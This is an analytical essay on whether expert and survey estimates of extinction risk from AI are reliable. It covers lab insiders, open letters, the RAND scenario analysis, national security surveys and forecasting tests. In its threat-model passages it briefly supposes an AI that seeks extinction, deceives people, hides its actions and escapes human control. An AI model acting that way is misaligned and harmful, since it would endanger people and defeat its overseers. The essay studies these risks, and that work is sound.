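| Evan Hubinger | Team leader, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Extinction from AI | None given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
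| Paul Christiano | Director, OpenAI Foundation | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | Extinction from AI | None given | Up to 20% |

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports the figures from Amodei and Musk. Amodei's 25% might cover a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war as well as extinction, so it doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger. After Coxon resigned, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed.

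Other leading figures think the fears are exaggerated. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called them a distraction, although he also said that AI companies would have to shut if their models proved unsafe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has dismissed the idea of extinction for years. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says the arguments "don't really hold water" and calls them science fiction. Of the three, only LeCun is an insider in the usual sense, since Nvidia mainly supplies the companies and Guerrero-Saade works elsewhere. Citing Musk and Amodei as "the people building AI" while leaving out LeCun therefore needs a justification.

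Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers are more frightened in private than they admit to the press. If so, leaders' public risk estimates are too low. Outsiders can't check this claim, and anyone who accepts it can treat any calm remark as hidden fear. Some of the employees in the Axios investigation made nearly the opposite complaint, that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but that many people at OpenAI did not.

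### Who gains from a warning

Many people suspect that the warnings are marketing, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Hubinger also posted his warning weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios found that people widely took the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Palisade's interviewees say that their concern is sincere, but people who were using such warnings as marketing would say the same.

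Hubinger's post was an odd advertisement, because customers want a powerful product that does as they ask, and he said that Anthropic doesn't know how to control what it is trying to build. The marketing explanation is also weak for people with nothing to sell. Christiano says he has no OpenAI shares. Irving has left the companies, although his non-profit presumably finds it easier to raise money when donors are worried.

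Guerrero-Saade suggests a different motive, that talk of doom helps companies recruit a certain type of person. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are scared of staff concluding that they work for the bad guys, because that would make it harder to hire and keep talent. Both could be right, because a company that recruits people worried about AI benefits if they believe that the technology is dangerous and that this company is the safest place to build it. Coxon's posts supported the first belief but attacked the second.

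The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports a cynical view that the biggest companies stress the dangers of AI to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Anthropic's conduct fits this only in part. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating, under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to one court in Washington that there was an imminent risk. Each order would lapse after 45 days. The bill would also stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans. A company that wanted heavy rules to keep out rivals would be unlikely to propose this, but one that wanted rules that suited it might. Neither reading shows whether Anthropic's staff believe their warnings.

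AI companies also benefit from reassuring people about extinction risk, because this protects sales, calms investors and weakens the case for proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Huang's company, for example, sells more chips when its customers build bigger models. Anthropic did warn prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the warning is weak evidence of what its leaders think. Investors can sue over dangers that a company failed to disclose, so lawyers put even remote ones in a prospectus.

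People who hold office may also soften what they say. Commenters on Christiano's statement discussed how much his new position had made him moderate his tone, and one called that a normal compromise for a director. Another asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which would have restricted his criticism of the company. Christiano confirmed that he had, and that he had never addressed it publicly. A former colleague in AI safety objected to the appointment because he thought ties to OpenAI had led researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with less integrity.

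Staff who stay have usually found some way to regard the work as acceptable, but they don't necessarily think the risk is low. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may stay because the danger seems remote, while someone who puts it at 30% may stay because she thinks a less careful person would replace her. Resignations are just as hard to interpret. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over what he saw as a broken safety culture. Zvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't even that worried about existential risk.

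### Statements against interest

Courts in many countries give special treatment to statements that damage the person who made them, on the theory that people seldom lie to their own disadvantage. Coxon's defenders can make a similar argument. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

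He did keep his shares in OpenAI. His posts put those shares at risk if warnings frighten investors, which would make his sacrifice larger than it looked, but the posts might have made him richer if warnings advertise a company's power. (He later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.) The rule about interest only helps once people agree on whether a warning helps or harms the speaker's interest. Hubinger's post is a sharper example of this difficulty, because people couldn't agree whether it was a blunder or an advertisement.

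People who warn about AI can also have interests besides money, such as winning admirers or job offers. Coxon's thread drew more than 100 million views. But it would be strange for him to give up Anthropic shares just before a share offering for a belief he didn't hold, so it is reasonable to take him as sincere.

However, the argument shows only that the belief is sincere. A sincere belief is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to hold it when the danger is real. Suppose that 30% of a company's staff would be gravely worried if the danger were real, and 25% would be if it were not, because the company attracts worried people anyway. An outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real (odds of 1 to 9). She then learns for certain that one employee, picked at random, is gravely worried. Her odds should rise by a factor of 30/25, to 1.2 to 9, which is a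 probability of just under 12%.

Companies with thousands of staff will probably produce a few dramatic resignations like Coxon's whether or not their products are dangerous, and those are the ones the public hears about. A resignation is stronger evidence when the person brings facts that others can check. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but that he feared what competitive pressure might lead it to do. The first statement weakened his own case, so it also deserves some extra weight under the rule about interest.

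### What a list of signatures shows

An open letter seems to avoid relying on one or two people. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What do AI company leaders think about extinction risk?* reports that the heads of three leading companies, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed warnings of this kind.

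The sentence contains no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could consistently sign it, just as the superforecasters in XPT favoured spending on AI risk despite their low estimates. A signature shows that a person considers the risk worth serious attention, but gives almost no indication of whether their estimate is nearer 1% or 50%.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July 2026, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them company co-founders. The letter urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown in AI development, so signing it shows support for a policy. Someone might support a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, while someone who expects catastrophe might oppose one because they think it would only help China.

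To turn 1,100 names into a share of opinion, a reader needs to know how many people could have signed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every signatory worked at one of the three companies and that these employ 10,000 people between them. Then 11% signed. If *b* is the share of staff who agree with the letter and *p* is the chance that someone who agrees will sign,

*b* × *p* = 11%.

If everyone who agreed with the letter signed it, 11% of staff agree with it. If one in five of those who agreed signed, 55% of staff agree, and if one in nine signed, nearly all do. People who agree may not sign because they never saw the letter, dislike one sentence in it or fear for their careers. These shares assume the companies employ 10,000 people, and would be halved if they employ 20,000.

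Because *p* is unknown, even an accurate staff count gives only a minimum for the share of staff who agree, assuming people sign only what they believe. ESPAI has a similar problem with non-respondents, but AI Impacts at least knows how many people it invited and can compare some of those who answered with those who didn't. The 1,100 signatures also don't show that supporters of a slowdown outnumber its opponents, because a letter against it might have drawn 2,000 names if anyone had organised one.

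A long list of signatures refutes the claim that hardly anyone inside the companies is worried enough to want a change of course. A co-founder's signature also shows that people with the power to act share the concern. Companies could find out much more directly what proportion of staff are worried by putting ESPAI's question to all employees in an anonymous survey and publishing the response rate with the answers.

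## Social scientists and specialists in other risks

Even an anonymous poll of every AI company's staff would mostly survey people who understand software. Biologists and security specialists know more than most programmers about how an AI system could kill people and what might stop it. Economists and sociologists study how fast technology spreads and how institutions behave under pressure. Both affect whether anyone would give an AI the power to kill people.

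### What it would take to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, led a 2025 analysis of whether AI could physically succeed in killing everyone. The analysis did not address whether an AI would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

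They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too widely scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team did consider pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of the world's 8.3 billion people to leave only the 5,000 in XPT's definition of extinction. A combination of pathogens might come close to that, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

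Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, but industry can make greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The team also listed four things the AI would need to do: acquire the aim of causing extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep running after society collapsed.

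Vermeer gives no probability and doubts that such forecasts help policymakers, but his analysis is useful for checking other people's estimates. For example, some XPT teams mentioned nuclear weapons as a means of extinction. His analysis would give a forecaster who relied heavily on that scenario a reason to move some of her probability from extinction to catastrophe.

Other specialists raised more practical obstacles in a September 2026 CNN article that Scripps News republished. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. He added that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that nuclear facilities are not connected to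 the public internet.

Soares thinks these objections overlook the danger he worries about, an AI that could start with almost nothing and invent its own weapons. It would not have to aim to kill anyone, because it might make the world uninhabitable for people while remaking it for some other purpose. If he is right, the first of Vermeer's four requirements is unnecessary.

The specialists' knowledge comes from cases where people made the weapons and other people tried to stop them. A system that makes its own plans might find a route no biologist has considered, so past failures are limited evidence about what it could do. But Soares has no past cases to cite, and the more obstacles he assumes a superintelligence would overcome, the less his conclusion depends on evidence. Xing calls this "handwaving". Specialists are therefore better able to say that a particular route is hard than to set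 an upper limit on the total risk.

### The argument against privileged access

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are and leaves no room for people who would frame the risk differently. They prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, as the AAAI's did.

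They cite Donald MacKenzie's *The certainty trough* (1998), a work in the sociology of technology, which found that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. One likely reason is that engineers see the failed tests and awkward compromises, while managers and customers mostly see the finished product.

O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", but they don't test it. They asked respondents how much their job involved AI, and 75% answered "mostly". The paper doesn't compare how certain this group was with the other respondents.

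Even if the finding holds for AI, it is unclear which group it favours. A university researcher is close to machine learning in general but one step removed from the unreleased models at the leading companies. Hubinger is about as close to those models as anyone, and he puts the risk above 10%. A person can also become less certain and more worried at the same time, as when a researcher who used to say 0.1% with confidence now says the risk could be 1% or 20%.

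The argument also counts against confident reassurances about AI. If nobody has special knowledge of the future, nobody can be sure that AI will remain a fairly normal technology.

### What national security professionals said

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between April and July 2026. The work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which is behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains that IST invited 350 people, found through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, some as generals or under secretaries. Surveys seldom include such people.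 A member of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, says in IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that their organization had found them very difficult to reach.

But more than 93% of them had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. Only 15% named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

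| Event | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33%, middle half 15–75% |
| AI causes more than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 40% of respondents said at least 5%, and 26% said at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | 50 years | A majority said less than 1% |

A respondent who gave 33% for loss of control and less than 1% for extinction must think loss of control would lead to extinction at most about 3% of the time. Christiano, by contrast, thinks most people could die if humans lose control permanently. Some respondents may have had something milder in mind, such as an AI agent that escapes for a while. But the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes a scenario with no way to regain control. If respondents read it that way, many of them would count it as disempowerment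 under ESPAI's definition. A journalist could then make the same 111 people look more worried than machine learning researchers by quoting the loss-of-control figure, or much calmer by quoting the extinction figure.

(The press release also says that 33% of respondents expected a loss of control. In fact, 33% was the median probability.)

The paper opens with the claim that a majority of national security experts see the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers about both the risk and their limit. It amounts to about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, such as 1–5%, so their estimate could be slightly below their limit. That leaves about 25 people who clearly thought the risk was too high.

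The sections for specialists better show what this group knows that others don't. Among 25 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 70% expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapon development within three years. Of the 42 who answered the nuclear questions, 62% ranked faulty or ambiguous advice from AI among their top three risks, and the same share included people trusting AI too readily under time pressure. These answers are mainly about people using AI badly, and little in them concerns an AI with aims of its own.

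Economists' views are harder to find. LEAP's expert panel includes dozens of economists, but the median catastrophe forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute has highlighted combine their answers with those of computer scientists and policy specialists.

### The MIT panel's 24 risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Delphi panel covers a wider range of professions. Its 272 members include academics, risk managers from financial firms and staff of government AI safety institutes, according to *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other hundred or so members must have come through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

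Members rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. This kept the ratings closer to members' expertise, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people may be especially worried about their own subject.

Under business as usual, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers and 12.8% for false information. With practical safety measures, the estimates for all 24 risks were lower, but none was below 5%.

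None of these is an estimate of extinction risk. The panel's threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths, is only about 0.012% of humanity, and a worldwide collapse of democracy would also count.

NDTV reported the results as a single 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe within five years. That is less than half the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The panel did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen.

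### Everyone is trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for when experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. Extinction risk involves so many fields that anyone who gives an overall probability is making some judgements outside their expertise.

Machine learning researchers go outside their field when they judge how easily a disease could spread or how governments would respond. Alignment specialists do too, as when Soares suggested that an AI might create its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Insiders have seen the newest models, but most have no special knowledge of weapons or politics. Superforecasters lack expertise in nearly every part of the question and rely on general forecasting skill instead.

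Specialists in other risks also make judgements outside their fields. IST's respondents gave 2032 as their median date for human-level AI, although few of them build AI. None of the three people on Vermeer's team is a biologist by job title, and his claim that an AI would have to aim for extinction to cause it is a judgement about alignment. Xing is trained in both biology and machine learning, but neither makes him an expert on what a superintelligence could do.

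Trespassing therefore can't be a reason to exclude any one group, but it can help in deciding which parts of a person's answer to trust. Xing's account of why viruses are hard to make deserves more weight than his view of how far AI will advance, and a machine learning researcher's reasons for expecting rapid progress deserve more weight than her guess about quarantine.

Experts can also mistake their own part of the question for the whole. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who works on nuclear risk, says that few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons and that programmers find it seductive to bring a machine to life. He thinks the material danger still lies in the weapons, which is roughly the view one would expect from a nuclear specialist. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and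 ecosystems. How well those models fit depends on whether AI systems behave like living populations, a question ecologists can't settle alone.

### Splitting the question and joining the answers

One way to limit trespassing is to give each discipline its own part of the question. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), does something like this in prose, with separate sections on biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and jobs. Outside specialists review early drafts, and the senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu. Another senior adviser, Thomas Dietterich, refused to take ESPAI, so a written assessment can include people who object to surveys that ask for probabilities.

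A single number combined from such a panel's answers depends heavily on how the risks are related. From the five MIT figures above, the chance of at least one of those catastrophes could be anywhere from 21.5%, the figure for the most likely one, to 90%, if no two could happen together. It would be 63% if the five were independent. Some clearly overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk.

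The same problem arises when several things must all happen, as with Vermeer's four requirements. Call them A, B, C and D. The probability that an AI meets all four is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C),

where P(B | A) means the probability of B if A is true. Suppose four specialists each study one requirement and each put its probability at 30%. If the requirements are independent, the probability of all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. But an AI that could take over chemical plants would probably also be good at deceiving people. If each later requirement has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are met, the answer is 0.3 × 0.8³, or about 15%. All four specialists could be right about their own 30% in either case.

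To avoid this, an organiser could tell the biologist to assume an AI that already meets the earlier requirements, and then ask whether it could get a pathogen made and released. But somebody has to describe that AI, and Soares and Xing would describe very different systems.

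## Whether anyone's skill at this question can be tested

Dividing the question among specialists helps only if they can estimate their own parts. Some critics doubt that anyone can, and conclude that nobody should cite any group's estimate of the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) makes the fullest case for this.

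Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, object to governments using these estimates, not to researchers making them. They argue that a government owes people reasons when it limits what they may do, and that a number alone is not a reason. If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting on it.

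In September 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and wrote in a new introduction that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't dismiss forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

### Three ways to justify a probability

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer, for example, looks at past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, but that is good enough for setting premiums.

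People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The choice of comparison may also greatly affect the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, one side started from mammal extinctions and the other from how slowly the world usually changes, and their median estimates differed more than a hundredfold.

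A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have recorded. They can then use physics, and some data from nuclear tests, to estimate the size of impact that would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. No comparable theory connects the design of an AI system to the chance that people lose control of it. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a good estimate would only help predict when such AI might arrive.

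A forecaster with neither a reference class nor a theory has to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that a quarter of XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. They also think the participants' written reasons read like speculation anyone could offer. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

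Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, takes a similar view in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She says predictions vary widely because "we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor would choose them too if forced to. They would have no grounds for this preference if they were completely clueless. It rests on the superforecasters' record on other subjects, so whether it is justified depends largely on whether their skill carries over to this one.

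### When expert judgement works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust only if the subject has regular patterns and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions are met.

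Extinction fails the second condition completely, since nobody can practise forecasting it and find out how they did. It may fail the first as well, because a single event has no pattern.

Some of the groups get prompt feedback on narrower questions. An alignment specialist who predicts how a model will behave in an experiment can check the prediction within days, and a machine learning researcher soon learns whether a new training method works. Both could become very good at those predictions. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and may not notice when they move from one to the other. A researcher could easily feel as sure about whether AI will cause human extinction as about the result of next month's experiment.

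Superforecasters also had feedback, though mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones.

### How XPT's forecasters did

XPT is a partial test because the same people answered questions about the near future and about 2100. The outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known. The total of 172 presumably counts each date in a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could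 easily be chance.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. So the tournament's participants had some skill, or at least made some effort. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

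The results on AI were worse. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
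| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The experts had assigned each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But rapid progress in language models probably explains all four, so it is safer to count them as roughly one success, worth perhaps 3 to 1.

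Even that success may not come from special knowledge of AI. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and progress in AI happened to be fast.

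The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views on the long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore can't use short-run accuracy to choose between XPT's 0.38% and 3%.

In XPT, people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but those who were good at predicting actual events did not. This weakens one of the arguments for the lower figure. However, 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and most of them weren't about AI, so a modest relationship between accuracy and risk estimates could have gone unnoticed. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of AI, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a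 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### How many rare events it would take

Narayanan and Kapoor think the small size of the probabilities creates a further problem. They imagine a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster, F, knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another, G, does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million.

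F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that proving it would take around a trillion forecasts under the scoring method that squares the gap between forecast and outcome. Logarithmic scoring, another common method, would still need about 100 million.

To see where the trillion comes from, let ε be the lowest probability G will give, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below ε, which are a share ε of the total. On those events G's average penalty is worse by roughly ε², so over all events the difference is about

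ε × ε² = ε³,

or one in a million. Luck moves a forecaster's average score by about √(0.1/*N*) after *N* events. For luck to shrink to roughly the size of the difference, *N* has to be about 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks, nobody can detect it.

That conclusion is too strong, because their calculation has F and G forecasting different events. Most of the luck comes from that difference, and much of it cancels out if both answer the same questions. Suppose F and G both forecast 1,000 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. About five of the events will happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. If G's forecasts were right, five or fewer would happen only about 7% of the time, so a thousand suitable questions would be enough to cast doubt on G. A forecaster who says 1% for one-in-a-million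 events is even easier to detect. If 1% were correct, the chance that none of 300 such events happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Testing people on rare events is therefore a large but possible job. But such a test can't show that the skill extends to AI. The questions would have to be about things like coups, earthquakes and bank failures, and a forecaster could be excellent at predicting all of these but still be hopeless on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's original complaint about reference classes still holds here.

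*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Philip Tetlock is now involved in, which has AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. These range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Researchers can score the forecasts of smaller disasters without waiting for a big one. So far the AI systems put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

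The idea resembles the astronomers' method of learning about large impacts from small ones, which works because the same physics applies to asteroids of every size. With AI, small disasters may have different causes from large ones. A faulty system might kill a thousand hospital patients through a simple error, whereas a takeover would probably need an AI that makes plans and hides them. Forecasters could build a good record on small disasters without learning much about large ones.

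### Answers that change with the wording

Surveyors can run a quicker test, which doesn't depend on how events turn out, by asking the same question in different ways. Someone with a real estimate should give roughly the same answer each time.

ESPAI's respondents often fail this test. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But in the 2023 round, the median date was 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In the 2024 round, the two dates were reportedly 2042 and 2098.

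The review suggests that the later date also allows time for businesses to adopt the technology. But ESPAI told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. Much of the 56-year gap therefore seems to come from the wording. The review adds that asking the question differently can move the date by ten to fifteen years, even with the same definition.

Members of the public were far less consistent about extinction. When XPT's organisers asked one group for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

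Because the organisers changed two things at once, it isn't clear whether the examples or the format caused the drop. The lower number isn't necessarily better, since the lightning example may have drawn people towards tiny numbers, just as a request for a percentage may draw them towards whole numbers between 0 and 100. But if such small changes can have this much effect, most of these people probably had no estimate in mind before somebody asked.

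In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace doubts that the same effect explains ESPAI's results. A researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% would presumably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. As far as Grace knows, only one study has found the effect. These are good reasons to think that most researchers who say 5% don't mean one in a million, but they don't show that the researchers could defend 5% against 1% or 15%.

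Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent, and vary so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. She adds that the group's combined answer could still be accurate, which is true because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The errors won't cancel out if most experts make the same mistake, and so far nobody has a way to check whether they do.

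### Why 241 language models agree

A study of AI systems shows why close agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people know the answer, even if wide disagreement suggests that they don't.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment. He ran each query five times and averaged the answers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

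The models' training data overlapped and probably included polls of experts and articles about those polls. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk himself says the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

Ten per cent is also a familiar figure in the public debate. According to Harford, Geoffrey Hinton recently told the BBC that the figure was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. A model trained on thousands of articles that repeat the number without the caveat might well produce 10% whatever the real risk was.

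The models are like Goldman's disciples, who believe whatever their guru says whether or not it is true. People would have written much the same articles over the past few years, and the models would have given much the same answers, whether the true risk was 0.1% or 50%.

Statisticians have a formula for how little a crowd adds when its members share their errors. If the errors of any two of *n* estimates have a correlation of ρ, averaging them all is only as good as averaging

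*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real figure for models trained on similar text could well be higher.

Two of Kauk's findings suggest that models may not simply be repeating published estimates. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Models that spent longer reasoning gave about the same central estimate but a higher worst case. More capable models might have a better basis for their answers, or might just reproduce more of what worried researchers have written. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and seeing whether its answer changes.

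The same reasoning applies to people, though less strongly. Researchers read one another's estimates too, and anyone asked for a number today has probably seen several. If the next survey finds that experts have moved closer to 10%, the reason may be new knowledge about AI or only familiarity with other people's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect XPT's published medians to have this effect on future tournaments, particularly if the organisers again reward participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

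### Estimating the risk and deciding to investigate

Grace responds to the charge that the numbers are guesses by arguing that policy rests on guesses anyway. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is betting on how large the dangers and benefits are, even if it never writes down the odds. She prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

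That reply treats expert opinion as an estimate of the risk, which requires the experts to have some skill at estimating. Her other argument is that the surveys refute the assumption that nobody in AI worries about extinction. This argument treats expert opinion as evidence that the concern deserves investigation, so a survey only has to find out what researchers believe. ESPAI can be good evidence of their beliefs even if it isn't good evidence about the future.

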